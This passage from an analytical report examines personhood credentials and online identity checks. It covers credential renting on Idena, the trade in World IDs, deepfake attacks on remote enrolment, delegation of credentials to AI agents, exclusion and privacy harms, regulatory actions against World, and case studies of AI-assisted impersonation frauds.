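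Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners (Liang, 2026, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*). Latvia expects to launch in the first half of 2027. Even Estonia, long a leader in digital identity, began looking for a supplier only in May 2026, and its information system authority (RIA) expected that signing a contract could take about a year (RIA, *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*).

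Using the wallet is voluntary. Public services that require electronic identification must accept it from the end of 2026, and some private companies, such as banks and telecoms providers, may have to do so a year later. These obligations concern identification, so a country can meet them with a wallet that does not limit how many accounts a person opens.

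## How personhood credentials are rented, stolen, forged and delegated

Even a perfectly enforced account limit shows only that someone enrolled. It doesn't show that the same person is using the account now, or that they are speaking for themselves. A valid credential can mislead a site in four ways:

| What happened | What the account limit still guarantees | What the site can't detect |
|---|---|---|
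| The holder rents the credential out | The customer gets at most k accounts per site from it | That the holder has handed over control |
| A thief uses it | The thief gets at most k accounts per site from it | That the owner has lost it |
| Someone enrols an invented person | Nothing, because each false enrolment brings another k accounts | That the issuer made a mistake |
| The holder lets an AI speak | The AI gets at most k accounts per site from it | Whether a person or a program is typing |

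In Porcelli's design, the site also can't tell a rented token from one that its owner gave to a helpful program.

### Renting on Idena

Idena, the network that tested everyone at the same time, is the best-documented case of renting. It launched in August 2019 and aimed to give each verified person one vote and one share of its cryptocurrency. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers its history up to a crisis in May 2022.

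Every one to three weeks, participants had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed pictures that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Very few people could solve a second set in time, so one person could rarely keep more than one account.

Idena also made accounts risky to buy. It locked up a fifth of each account's rewards as a deposit, which anyone with the account's private key could withdraw. Withdrawing it cancelled the account's verified status, so a seller who had kept a copy of the key could take the deposit immediately after the sale and leave the buyer with an unverified account.

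Operators got around this by hiring people instead of buying their accounts. The recruits took the tests, while the operators held the keys and collected the rewards. Some operators gave recruits modified software that hid the key from them. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about finding more than 500 people who would take the tests for payment in local currency.

In March 2021 Idena began letting accounts join openly declared pools, hoping to make these arrangements visible. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. By then most new accounts were joining large pools.

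Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. All of them showed signs that the operator had the members' keys, such as many accounts making the same transaction at once. Payments between pools suggested that only 23 separate operators ran them. In May 2022 the network looked like this:

| Group | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The three largest operators | About 19% | About 24% |
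| All 23 operators | At least 40% | About 48% |
| People running their own accounts | 27% | 18% |

An account earned a median of $14 per test, and less than $2 when the cryptocurrency's price was low. Nobody knows how much of this the recruits received. The study puts median hourly wages at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, where two large operators said they paid people. If recruits earned those wages and a test took 15 minutes, the operator paid them 18 to 55 cents per test and kept more than $13 of the median reward.

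At that rate, 10,000 recruits would cost about $1,800 to $5,500 per test, or $47,000 to $142,000 a year with a test every two weeks. Phone checks for 10,000 accounts cost a one-time $1,000. Repeated tests therefore make sockpuppets more expensive, and these figures leave out the work of finding recruits. The Indonesian operator, one of the largest, had about 1,400 accounts, far fewer than 10,000.

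The 40% figure is an inference. Blockchain records can suggest who held a key, but not what the account's owner had agreed to, and some owners may have knowingly handed over their keys for convenience. The two operators who admitted paying people controlled about 14% of accounts. For the rest, Ohlhaver and colleagues rely partly on having found no advertisements for key-holding services and no complaints from cheated customers. But they left out 84 medium-sized pools with 21.5% of accounts, so the true share could be higher.

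Two of the three authors own Idena's cryptocurrency, and one of them founded the network, so there is reason to be cautious about their claim that bots never passed the puzzles during those years. This conflict of interest casts less doubt on their findings about renting, which reflect badly on Idena.

An Egyptian operator shared images of children taking part, and it is unclear whether anyone paid them or they thought it was a game. Whether recruits understood the arrangement matters a great deal for judging how operators treated them, but it matters less to a site that wants to count independent participants, because one operator controls the accounts either way.

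Idena limited the political damage by giving each declared pool a single vote. Pools with more than 15 members held 61% of accounts but only 2.4% of votes. This worked because operators saved money by declaring their pools. Someone running sockpuppets on a social network would have no such incentive.

Outsiders could also study Idena because its transactions were public. A credential that protects honest users' privacy by keeping each person's accounts unlinkable would also protect the operator, because it would leave much less evidence of renting.

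### The trade in World IDs

World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and has rewarded them with cryptocurrency. In May 2023, as the project prepared to launch, Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* relayed a Chinese outlet's report that fraudsters were offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30. ForkLog's *Worldcoin to bolster security to tackle the biometric black market* (2023) reported that buyers in China, where the app was unavailable, wanted the sign-up bonus.

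The company denied that it had a problem with black-market iris scans, but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud in which people's World IDs ended up in someone else's app. A person can commit this kind of fraud by scanning their own eyes at the Orb and selling the resulting credential.

World promised better security and a way for people to recover their IDs. It planned to let them replace an ID by returning to an Orb, but as far as Ohlhaver and colleagues knew, it had not introduced this by December 2023. Recovery can discourage sales as well as help victims, because a buyer will pay less for an ID the seller can take back.

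The later evidence is weaker. On 28 April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged that World had created a black market for verified accounts (Basu, 2026, *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*). He shared a screenshot of accounts on sale from $0.50 each, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT сompares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*, which doesn't specify whether an Orb had verified them. Biometric Update reported that World's app had nearly 40 million users in February 2026 but only about 17 million verified people, so someone can have an account in the app without an eye scan.

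Taken at face value, these prices give very different costs for 10,000 accounts on one site:

| What the attacker buys | Price each | Price of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| World account, from the 2026 screenshot | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| World ID, from the 2023 report | $30 | $300,000 |

An operation that expects to earn $50,000 would give up at $30 per account but not at 50 cents. Neither World price is reliable enough to show whether it would give up. Both are asking prices, and the 2023 report did not establish that the scans were genuine or that anyone had registered with them. Buyers at the time wanted a bonus, so the price probably depended on what they expected the cryptocurrency to be worth. An order for 10,000 would have been about 0.6% of all World IDs at the time, which might have pushed the price up.

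The table's prices also cover different things. A phone code opens one account on one site, whereas a World ID could open an account on every site that accepts it. A $30 credential used on 30 sites costs $1 per account. But a site can permanently ban a credential, whereas an attacker can replace a banned phone number for ten cents.

### Theft

A victim of theft wants the credential back, unlike someone who rents it out. Adler and colleagues therefore require credentials to expire, or holders to confirm periodically that they still have control. If a credential lasts 30 days and a thief takes it at a random moment, it will work for another 15 days on average. A shorter lifetime would give the thief less time to use it, but honest users would have to renew more often.

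To cancel a stolen credential before it expires, the issuer has to keep records that identify it, which creates a privacy problem. Short expiry dates reduce the need for these records.

World has proposed using the user's phone to compare their face with that of the person who enrolled. That could stop a thief, but World acknowledges in its technical paper, quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues, that the phone might not be running the right software or receiving genuine camera images. The check would be even less effective against renting, since an operator can pay the real holder to show their face when needed, just as Idena's recruits came back for repeated tests.

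Thieves can also steal a personhood credential through its recovery process, as they can with other keys. A thief might try to recover someone else's World ID with leaked iris data, but would also have to fool the Orb.

### Deceiving the issuer

False enrolment is the most dangerous failure because the account limit does not contain it. Searching for duplicates doesn't help either, because the issuer compares each new face or eye with those already enrolled, and an image generator can produce a new face every time.

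Many remote checks ask for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie or short video. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a mask or a screen. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false video directly to the software. The main international standard for testing these checks, ISO/IEC 30107, covers presentation attacks but not injection attacks, so a product that passes may still be vulnerable to injection.

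Attackers can generate a selfie and a licence, but they can also buy photographs of real people holding their passports, as Adler and colleagues note. Genuine documents are available in bulk too. *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale* (McConvey, 2026) reports a breach at a company that checks identity documents.

A remote check can reject nearly every fake and still be cheap to defeat. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt costs 20 cents and one in 50 succeeds. A credential for an invented person then costs $10 on average. If better fakes raise the success rate to one in ten, the cost falls to $2. The issuer can raise the cost again by limiting retries, but only if it can tell that the attempts come from the same attacker.

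Checking the document against government records would expose an invented licence, but not a stolen one. Adler and colleagues point out that a US service for checking driving licences doesn't compare the applicant's picture with the one on file. An attacker can use each stolen document only once per issuer, so 10,000 documents yield at most 10,000 credentials from each. But the issuer may later reject the real owners as duplicates.

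Enrolling people in person removes most of the advantage that AI gives impostors. The in-person visit can be to an organization other than the credential's issuer. For example, a passport can show that its holder once went through in-person steps to get it, provided the credential's issuer checks more than a picture of the passport.

In-person enrolment can still fail. In its technical paper, World expects that the Orb "may get spoofed or compromised by determined actors". Biometric Update mentions a report that hackers installed password-stealing malware on Orb operators' devices. A compromised Orb would probably be worse than a convincing fake eye, because it might enrol invented people in bulk. An issuer should therefore be able to cancel every credential that came from a particular enrolment device.

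### How far World has spread

Scanning people in person is slow. By its own count, World had about 1.7 million verified people in May 2023 and nearly 18 million in April 2026. At its average pace between those dates, it would need more than 170 years to reach its goal of one billion. It may speed up, but for now a social network that required a World ID would lose most of its users.

World has been more successful at finding business partners. In April 2026 it announced arrangements with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Shopify, Okta and the investment firm VanEck, despite regulators' orders against it in several countries, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. The company behind World laid off staff in June. In July the World Foundation raised $52.5 million, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as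 AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026).

In October World ID became generally available to Zoom's business customers, and World offered to put Orbs in clients' offices. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, notes that some of the first firms due to try it, including Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, had bought World's cryptocurrency, either directly or through their cryptocurrency arms. Their participation is therefore weak evidence of demand from customers with no stake in World's success.

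That month, World also launched tools for banks that combine cryptographic credentials, checks that a live person is present, and verification for AI agents, according to Singal (2026) in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

Calls and banking also require knowing who someone is, which a World ID doesn't establish. A company that wants to recognise its finance director has to confirm who she is when it links her credential to her staff record. An Orb in the office could make the linking easier, but it would be the company's own check that protected against impersonation.

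### Letting an AI speak

Using an AI under one's own credential isn't necessarily abuse, since someone may want an assistant to answer routine messages or book a table. The account limit also reduces the harm from bad uses. Adler and colleagues give the example of a person who hands a verified dating account to an AI to run a romance scam. The AI can still run the scam, but from one profile instead of hundreds.

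The account limit doesn't restrict how much the AI does with that profile, and the AI can write all night. Porcelli's design therefore also lets a site limit the rate of requests. If a person may open N sessions in a period, each lasting T hours and allowing R pages an hour, they or their software can fetch at most N × R × T pages. For example, two eight-hour sessions at 100 pages an hour allow 1,600 pages.

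AI agents are much harder to count than people, which complicates giving each agent its own credential. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, notes that a proof based on a human body doesn't carry over to software that anyone can copy at almost no cost. According to *AI Identity* (2026), hundreds of copies could present one agent's credential at once to inflate a vote. Tying the credential to one piece of secure hardware would make copying more expensive, but an operator could still buy more hardware.

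Several proposals therefore tie agents to a person, called the principal. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving each agent explicit permissions and linking its actions to a verifiable human. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes among its controls one root credential per human principal, with each agent bound to a principal.

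Combined with a personhood credential, such a scheme could work like this:

1. A woman proves to a forum that she is a distinct person and receives a pseudonym there.
2. She signs a statement that names her agent's public key, lists what the agent may do and gives an expiry date.
3. The agent signs its requests with its own key and attaches her statement.
4. The forum checks both signatures and counts everything her agents do against her allowance.

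If she runs 100 copies of her agent, they share one allowance. If one sends spam, the forum can stop them all by banning her pseudonym, without learning her name. With a contract, though, the other side may need to know whom to sue. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that linking an agent to a person's identity could help show that the agent made a contract on that person's behalf, but warns that such links won't suit every use and that confidentiality needs protection.

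A credential that links an agent to a person proves who authorised the agent, but not whose instructions it is following. *AI Identity* notes that an attacker may trick a genuine agent into working for them. The agent's credential will still be valid, but limiting its permissions reduces the damage. For example, an agent that can only post on a forum can't withdraw money from its owner's bank account.

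Some agents may have no identifiable human behind them, for example because the owner has disappeared or lost control. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites this as a reason to give such systems a default legal status of their own. A forum can simply refuse any agent without a principal, but that doesn't help someone the agent has already harmed, who needs a person or company to hold responsible.

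The forum also cannot make people declare their agents, just as a website cannot make every crawler sign its requests. If the woman gave the software her own credential, the software would look like an ordinary member.

A sockpuppet operator could also combine delegation with renting by paying 10,000 people to authorise one agent each. Every signature would be genuine, and every agent would have a human principal. If the forum discovered the scheme, it would ban the people who had rented out their names, and the operator could recruit others. The risk of a ban might deter people only if they understood what they were signing, and many of Idena's recruits apparently did not know what their keys were for.

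## Who is excluded or exposed by identity checks

Any check that makes fake identities more expensive also costs some honest people something. Some can't get the credential at all. Others qualify for it, but the check rejects them by mistake. Others could pass, but doing so would put them in danger. Each of the five mechanisms imposes all three costs on somebody:

| Mechanism | Who can't get it | Who fails by mistake | Whom it endangers |
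|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-verified handle | People without the money or skill for a domain | Owners whose renewal payment fails | Critics whose domain seller knows their name |
| Digital signature | Very few, since software makes keys for free | People who lose their only device | Anyone who may need to deny writing something |
| Verification badge | People without the fee, document or employer it requires | Genuine people whom reviewers take for impostors | People whose documents leak |
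| Provenance record | Owners of older phones and cameras | Photographers whose camera maker revokes its certificates | Sources whose photograph reveals a time or place |
| Personhood credential | People without papers, or far from a scanner | People whose eyes seem to match a stranger's | People whose phone the police seize |

The harm from failing an identity check depends on what people lose. A forum that requires a personhood credential stops anyone without one from posting, whereas Bluesky users without their own domain can still post under a free handle.

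### People who can't get a credential

More than 800 million people, about one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The figure was 850 million in 2021. More than half are children whose births were never registered, so fewer than 400 million are adults. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* places 412 million of the total in sub-Saharan Africa, and more than 85% in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Women are often less likely than men to hold an ID. In Niger, the gap is about 20 percentage points.

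Phone checks are also a problem for people without an ID, about 41% of whom say they can't buy a SIM card. The Cambridge researchers who priced fake accounts want governments to enforce ID checks on SIM buyers, which would shut out more people wherever shops now sell SIM cards without asking for ID.

A personhood credential built on a digital identity system, as the EU wallet could be, would exclude far more people. The World Bank counts 2.9 billion people without access to a digital ID that works for online transactions. *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026) puts the number of adults among them at 1.8 billion. People who have a digital ID may still be unable to use it. In Vietnam, 70% of adults own one, but fewer than 20% have used it.

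Eichholtzer also warns of a "smartphone trap", in which a wallet that needs an expensive phone excludes the poorest people. One of her remedies is a code printed on paper. That works for showing an identity record at a clinic, but paper can't calculate a separate pseudonym for each website. Someone who used the same code everywhere would be easy to track.

Biometric issuers have an advantage because an eye scan requires no birth certificate, but the applicant needs a scanner within reach and a phone to hold the credential. DiResta, who co-wrote the 2024 paper proposing personhood credentials, points out in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* that some people have no eyes or hands, that manual labour wears down fingerprints, and that faces change with age.

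A domain requires less paperwork but more skill. The owner has to choose a registrar, pay online, find the DNS settings and paste a line of text into the right field, then renew the domain every year. A $10 domain costs more than three days' income for someone living on $3 a day. An employer can spare its staff this work and expense by giving them subdomains, as the New York Times does, but freelancers and unemployed people have no employer to do this for them.

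### People the check rejects by mistake

A duplicate check compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Suppose two different people match by mistake with probability f, and N people have enrolled. If the comparisons are independent, the newcomer avoids every mistaken match with probability (1 − f)^N. The check therefore wrongly rejects the newcomer with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N.

World has enrolled about 18 million people, so let N be 18 million. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of an older Worldcoin white paper, gives three values of f for a single eye:

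| Source of the rate | f for one eye | Chance of wrongful rejection, one eye | Chance if both eyes must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC's algorithm | 1 in 100 million | 16.5% | 1 in 560 million |
| John Daugman's system | 1.1 in 10 million | 86.2% | 1 in 4.6 million |
| Worldcoin's early cautious estimate | 1 in 1 million | Over 99.99% | 1 in 56,000 |

The last column replaces f with f², which assumes that a chance match in one eye doesn't make a match in the other more likely. A check on one eye would have become useless long ago. A check on both eyes, at Daugman's rate, would have wrongly rejected about two people while the first 18 million enrolled. The white paper put Worldcoin's own system close to Daugman's rate. At a billion people, the total would be about 6,000, or 500,000 on the cautious estimate.

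Test results from NIST, the US standards agency, look much worse, but NIST chose its setting to compare products, and an issuer can choose a stricter one. At the setting in NIST's *IREX 10*, 1% of iris searches using both eyes wrongly find a match among 500,000 people. That implies an f of about 2 in 100 million, which would reject 30% of newcomers with 18 million people enrolled.

Iris-recognition software treats two iris codes as different eyes when the share of bits that differ exceeds a threshold. Lowering that threshold from 0.33 to 0.29 cuts false matches from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 13 billion, according to *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*. With 18 million people enrolled, a newcomer's risk of being falsely matched to one of them falls from 98.9% to 0.14%. The title's claim therefore holds only for issuers that keep lowering the threshold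 as they enroll more people.

A stricter matching rule makes it easier for cheats to enrol twice. In the white paper's figures, NEC's algorithm fails to recognise a returning eye 4.5% of the time. If the system flags a repeat enrolment only when both eyes match, a cheat gets through when it fails to recognise either one. If the failures are independent, that would happen in 8.8% of repeat enrolments, or about one in 11. By the same reasoning, Daugman's system would miss about one in 3,600.

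A cheat can also try to cause a miss by blinking, moving or looking away from the camera, since NIST finds that misses tend to happen when people do these things. An issuer can refuse poor images, but that also turns away honest people who can't keep their eyes open or hold still.

For honest applicants, a scanner that can't read their eyes is probably a bigger problem than a stranger whose eyes match theirs. The same is true of checks that people have to repeat. DiResta cites reports that failed biometric checks in Aadhaar, India's identity system, kept eligible people from getting food rations. These people had already enrolled, but the software failed to recognise them.

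People rejected by an identity check need a way to appeal, but appealing can expose their identity documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers had compromised a customer-support contractor and might have seen photos of about 70,000 users' IDs. The users had submitted the photos to appeal decisions about their age.

### People a check puts in danger

Discord's users faced identity theft, but a leak can also get people arrested, fired or found by a violent former partner. The Tea app asked women for selfies and ID photographs before letting them share warnings about men they had dated. It then exposed selfies, documents and private messages despite promising to delete the images, according to *The growing debate over age verification laws*.

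Age checks are creating more such collections. Since 2022, twenty-five US states have passed laws requiring websites with material "harmful to minors" to check visitors' ages. For *Papers, Please* (2026), Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues visited the million most popular websites in August 2025 from Texas and Georgia, which had such laws, and from New York, which did not. They searched for code from 30 known verification companies and found it on more than 1,500 sites in each of the two states with laws.

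Yoti served over 60% of the verifying sites, according to Georgia Tech's summary of *Papers, Please*. Its checks collected enough browser and device data to recognise a visitor later, and passed information to other companies that process cards, locate addresses or validate documents. When visitors proved their age with a credit card, the payment company Stripe learned which site they wanted to see. Yoti has said it fixed that. Because so many sites use the same company, a breach there could affect visitors to hundreds of sites at once.

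Many people won't risk submitting their face or ID to an age check. In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (2026), Lin, Zhang and colleagues invited 1,635 adults to watch clips from R-rated romantic films, then told them to prove their age through AgeGuardian, a mock-up service that kept all data on the participant's device. When the check only meant ticking a box, 99% completed it. Completion fell to 86% for a check based on an email address, 51% for an AI estimate from a face, and 23% for a photograph of a government ID. With a promise to use the data only for the check and then delete it, 27% completed the ID check, a difference too small to rule out chance.

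Some participants probably decided that a few film clips weren't worth it, or distrusted a company they had never heard of. More people might give the same document to a well-known bank. Still, about three in four of these adults dropped out, even though they had volunteered to see the clips.

Dissidents and whistleblowers have more to lose from identity checks. An activist may need to show that she is a real person without showing which one, as DiResta points out, and a document check makes that impossible. A domain may also identify her if the registrar knows who paid for it and the government can demand its records. If a whistleblower signs a message to a journalist with a key that others know is hers, she creates lasting evidence, because anyone who obtains the message can confirm that it came from her key. A photograph's provenance record can also expose a source if it gives the time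 or place.

Personhood credentials protect this activist much better, because the issuer can't see where she uses hers. They don't hide her network address, though. Porcelli notes that only Tor does.

If police seize her phone and extract the secret behind her credential, they can calculate her pseudonym for any site and search for it in seized or leaked records, even if she has deleted the forum's app. A credential that protects her from the issuer can therefore make her easier to identify after an arrest than an anonymous account with a random name would.

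### South Korea's real-name rule

In July 2007, South Korea began requiring people to verify their identity, normally with a resident registration number, before posting on any website with more than 300,000 daily visitors. Most sites still displayed nicknames, but the operators could find out who was behind them. Supporters hoped to reduce abuse and false rumours after several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments.

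In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim searched posts from two political forums for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions. They compared the periods before and after the law, and checked the results against the same dates a year earlier. The share of aggressive posts fell on the forum with nicknames. The share didn't change on a newspaper's forum that had always displayed real names, which makes it more likely that the law caused the fall on the nickname forum.

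The improvement came mainly from people who posted often, while occasional users swore about as much as before. Korea's communications regulator found an even smaller effect, a 0.9% drop in malicious comments, according to Poynter (2012).

Studies disagree about whether the law discouraged people from posting. Cho and Kim found no link between the law and participation, but a 2010 article in a Seoul National University journal found fewer posts, comments and participants after the law, and more deleted posts. The number of posts also rises and falls with political news, which makes a chilling effect hard to measure. Neither study can detect whether a particular person decided against revealing something important.

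In July 2011 hackers took the personal details of about 35 million users of two Korean services, Nate and Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. A 2007 law had required sites to collect users' identities, but it was not the only cause of the exposure, because most large Korean sites already verified identities at sign-up before then.

The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down on 23 August 2012. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) reports that the judges found no proof that the law had reduced libel or false rumours, and thought fear of punishment discouraged dissent. The finding on libel and rumours doesn't contradict Cho and Kim, since people can spread a lie without swearing. The law had also driven users, including prominent critics of the government, to foreign services such as Twitter that didn't ask for their names.

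This is good evidence against making websites identify everyone who comments. It is weaker evidence about personhood credentials, because they would have given those websites no names to lose or hand to prosecutors.

### Regulators against World

World avoids names as well, but it has to collect eye scans, and regulators on four continents have objected to how it does so:

| Place | Action | Main grounds |
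|---|---|---|
| Spain | Temporary ban, March 2024 | Too little information, scans of minors, no way to withdraw consent |
| Portugal | 90-day ban, March 2024 | Similar complaints, especially about minors |
| Hong Kong | Order to stop scanning, May 2024 | Unnecessary collection and storage for up to ten years |
| South Korea | Fines of about 1.1 billion won, September 2024 | Failure to inform people properly, including about transfers abroad |
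| Germany (Bavaria) | Order to allow full deletion and erase some data, December 2024 | No sufficient legal basis for some of the data |
| Brazil | Ban on paying for scans, January 2025 | Payment can prevent consent from being free |
| Kenya | Suspension in August 2023, court order to delete data in May 2025 | No adequate impact assessment, and consent obtained with cryptocurrency |

The Bavarian authority leads the EU's oversight of World because the company's European office is in Bavaria. Biometric Update also reported that a provincial authority in Buenos Aires had fined World. In April 2026, Biometric Update still described World as banned or under regulatory enforcement in all seven places in the table.

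World appealed against the Bavarian order, arguing that its current system makes the data anonymous. Tools for Humanity, the company behind the Orb, says the device turns the eye images into a numerical code, deletes the images after the check and leaves an encrypted copy on the user's phone. According to the company, a group of computers then stores fragments of the code and compares them with new ones, without any single computer holding the whole code.

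Better storage is a serious answer to the reasonable fear of a central database of iris scans. INSS's *The Orb's Eye* points out that people can't replace their irises after a leak as they would a password. But better storage doesn't address Brazil's and Kenya's objections to paying people for scans, or explain how minors came to be scanned in Spain and Portugal.

The Bavarian order also exposes a conflict in any system that uses people's bodies to check that each person enrols only once. If World erases someone's code, that person can enrol again and open a second account on every site, because World can no longer recognise them. But keeping the code means the person can't fully withdraw. An issuer could make people wait some months before enrolling again, which would slow cheats down without resolving the conflict.

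### Would personhood credentials become compulsory?

Critics fear that a credential people can choose to use today will become one they can't live without, and that its issuers will gain power over who may speak. The argument runs like this:

1. As AI accounts multiply, websites benefit from requiring a personhood credential.
2. So many websites require one that living without it becomes impractical.
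3. A few issuers supply nearly all the credentials.
4. An issuer can refuse or cancel anyone's credential.
5. Those few issuers can therefore exclude people from much of public life online.

Premise 4 holds in any workable system, because an issuer must be able to deal with fraud. Premise 3 is plausible. DiResta warns of a "personhood oligopoly", and Yoti gained its share of the age-check market even though no law required websites to use a single provider.

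Past identity systems have spread beyond their first use, which supports premise 2. The US government introduced Social Security numbers in 1936 to keep records of pension contributions, and the card carried a notice that it was not for identification. A presidential order extended their use across federal agencies in 1943, the tax authority adopted them in 1962, and banks had to collect them from 1970. South Korea's identity rule expanded faster, from election forums in 2005 to 37 large websites in 2007 and 153 in 2009. Governments drove much of the expansion in both cases.

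Premise 1 is the weakest, at least for social media. In a survey by DiResta and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than 75% of respondents said they would use such credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25% said they would for social media. A social network that required a credential could lose most of its users to a competitor that didn't. That risk would be much smaller if the law required competitors to check credentials too.

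Supporters of personhood credentials, including Adler and colleagues, argue for having many issuers. This helps most with wrongful rejections. If three issuers each wrongly reject 1% of applicants, and their errors are independent, all three would wrongly reject the same person in one case out of a million.

It helps less against concentrated power. A website that wants a strict limit on accounts has a reason to accept only one or two issuers. More issuers also means more careless ones. DiResta reports that the founder of Humanity Protocol admitted, in leaked audio, that only about one million of its nine million Human IDs belonged to people it had verified. Several issuers may also depend on the same passport, so a government that withholds a person's passport shuts them out of all of those issuers. Somebody also has to decide which issuers to trust, and Porcelli leaves open whether that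 should be the EU, each country or each website.

Unlinkable pseudonyms protect better against retaliation. An issuer that dislikes an anonymous post can't find out whose credential to cancel. But it can still cancel a known opponent's credential without knowing anything about that person's accounts. Short expiry dates, which limit the damage from theft, make it easier to shut an opponent out. If credentials last 30 days and websites ask for fresh proof, the issuer can refuse renewal every month. Georgia Tech's researchers see a similar danger in digital driving licences, whose specification doesn't settle how cancellation should work.

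The age-check study gives a reason to doubt another reply, that nobody has to use a credential. It found verification on more than 500 sites visited from New York, where no law required it. Most of these sites seem to have been covered by other states' laws, and their operators may have found it simpler to check everyone. The finding shows that a mandate can affect people outside the state that passed it, but not that credentials become compulsory with no mandate anywhere. Compliance was also low. Even in Texas and Georgia, the researchers detected checks on fewer than 15% of sites that labelled themselves as adult, though they may have missed checks that appear only after login.

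A platform also pressures people to use an optional credential if it ranks verified accounts higher. An activist without one could still post, but few people would see the posts. X already ranks paid accounts higher.

Finally, supporters point to the harms of doing nothing. DiResta argues that it leaves ordinary people to protect themselves from scams and fraud. Even in an open forum that bans nobody, sockpuppets can silence people by harassing them until they leave or burying their comments under thousands of fake ones. Adler and colleagues add that institutions under pressure may turn to checks that tie people's legal identities to everything they do online.

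That comparison is fair, since several governments and many websites already ask for passports and facial images. A personhood credential would clearly be better for someone who must now upload a driving licence to comment. But it helps only where it replaces the upload. A forum that now requires no identification would become harder to join if it adopted the credential, and the people it lost would include some who lack identity papers, a suitable phone or a government they can trust.

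## Five documented deceptions tested against every mechanism

Attackers look for whatever nobody is checking, so a mechanism can work as designed and still be irrelevant to a real fraud. The five cases below range from a single fake voice to 20,000 emails. The statements about what each mechanism would have changed are untested, and they assume that the mechanism was in place and that people or their software used it.

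### Fake FBI agents

People who have just lost money to a scam are good targets for another one. In July 2026 the FBI described two ways scammers reach them by posing as staff connected with its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports of online fraud. In one, a victim tells the scammers they plan to report the scam, and a supposed FBI agent then contacts the victim on Facebook Messenger with a link for updating the report. In the other, an AI-generated video shows a senior FBI leader urging victims to file a complaint on a website that imitates IC3's.

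The fake agent needs only a profile and good timing, so that version may not have involved AI. In the other version, AI supplied the face. The fake website was crude, with a one-page form and every other link leading back to the home page.

The victims' best way to spot the copy was its web address, because the real site's address ends in .gov. But many probably would not have checked, judging by the people who mistook a tinyurl.com page for Google's. A passkey would not have helped, since the fake form didn't ask anyone to log in. Badges, domain handles and signed messages would have helped only victims who noticed that the agent had none. A provenance record might have labelled the video as AI-made if the scammers had used a tool that adds one and had not removed it. A personhood credential would not have stopped one person from posing as one agent, but it would have made a banned profile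 harder to replace.

Facebook could have done more than any victim. IC3 has no social media accounts, so Facebook could reject every profile in its name. That would not catch a profile in an individual agent's name. Victims also can't safely ignore every call from someone claiming to be an agent, because agents from local field offices do sometimes contact people who have filed reports. They would have to call the field office to check.

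### A secretary of state on Signal

In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The operator contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The operator left voicemails for at least two of them. AI produced both the voice and the text, and the likely aim, according to the cable, was "gaining access to information or accounts". As of 10 July, there was no public evidence that the messages had fooled anyone (Goldman, 2025).

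The display name looked like an official email address, but ASIS International notes that the address did not work. Signal lets users type any display name. If Signal had checked the domain, as Bluesky does for handles, the impostor would have failed because they did not control state.gov. Of the five cases, this one supports domain checks most clearly. The impostor could have avoided the check by using plain "Marco Rubio", but would have lost the official-looking address.

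Signatures would also have worked if the ministers' phones had already held a key that the State Department had confirmed as Rubio's. Signal's key checks could not help with a first message from a new account. A badge granted by the department would have helped recipients who looked for one. A personhood credential would not have stopped the impostor, who needed only one account. Nobody would have noticed that the fake voicemails lacked provenance records, because genuine voicemails don't normally carry them.

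The cable also described an unrelated campaign, linked to Russia, whose operators invented a State Department official rather than impersonating a real one. They invited targets to a meeting and tried to get them to connect an outside app to their Gmail accounts. No real official could complain of being impersonated, but a domain check or an employer's badge would still have exposed the fake. A passkey on the Gmail account would not have prevented the theft, because the owner would have logged in properly and then granted the app access.

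### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email from someone posing as its UK-based chief financial officer. He was suspicious, but a group video call with people who appeared to be the officer and other colleagues persuaded him. He then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, and realised he had been deceived when he checked with head office, according to Fortune (2024).

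The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, explains that the police concluded the fraudsters had recorded the call with computer-generated colleagues in advance, and that the employee never interacted with the fraudsters during it. They built the fakes from public YouTube videos, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports. The fake officer gave his instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. The Standard adds that the fraudsters also used email, WhatsApp and one-to-one video calls. The AI-generated meeting was therefore one part of a fraud that lasted a week.

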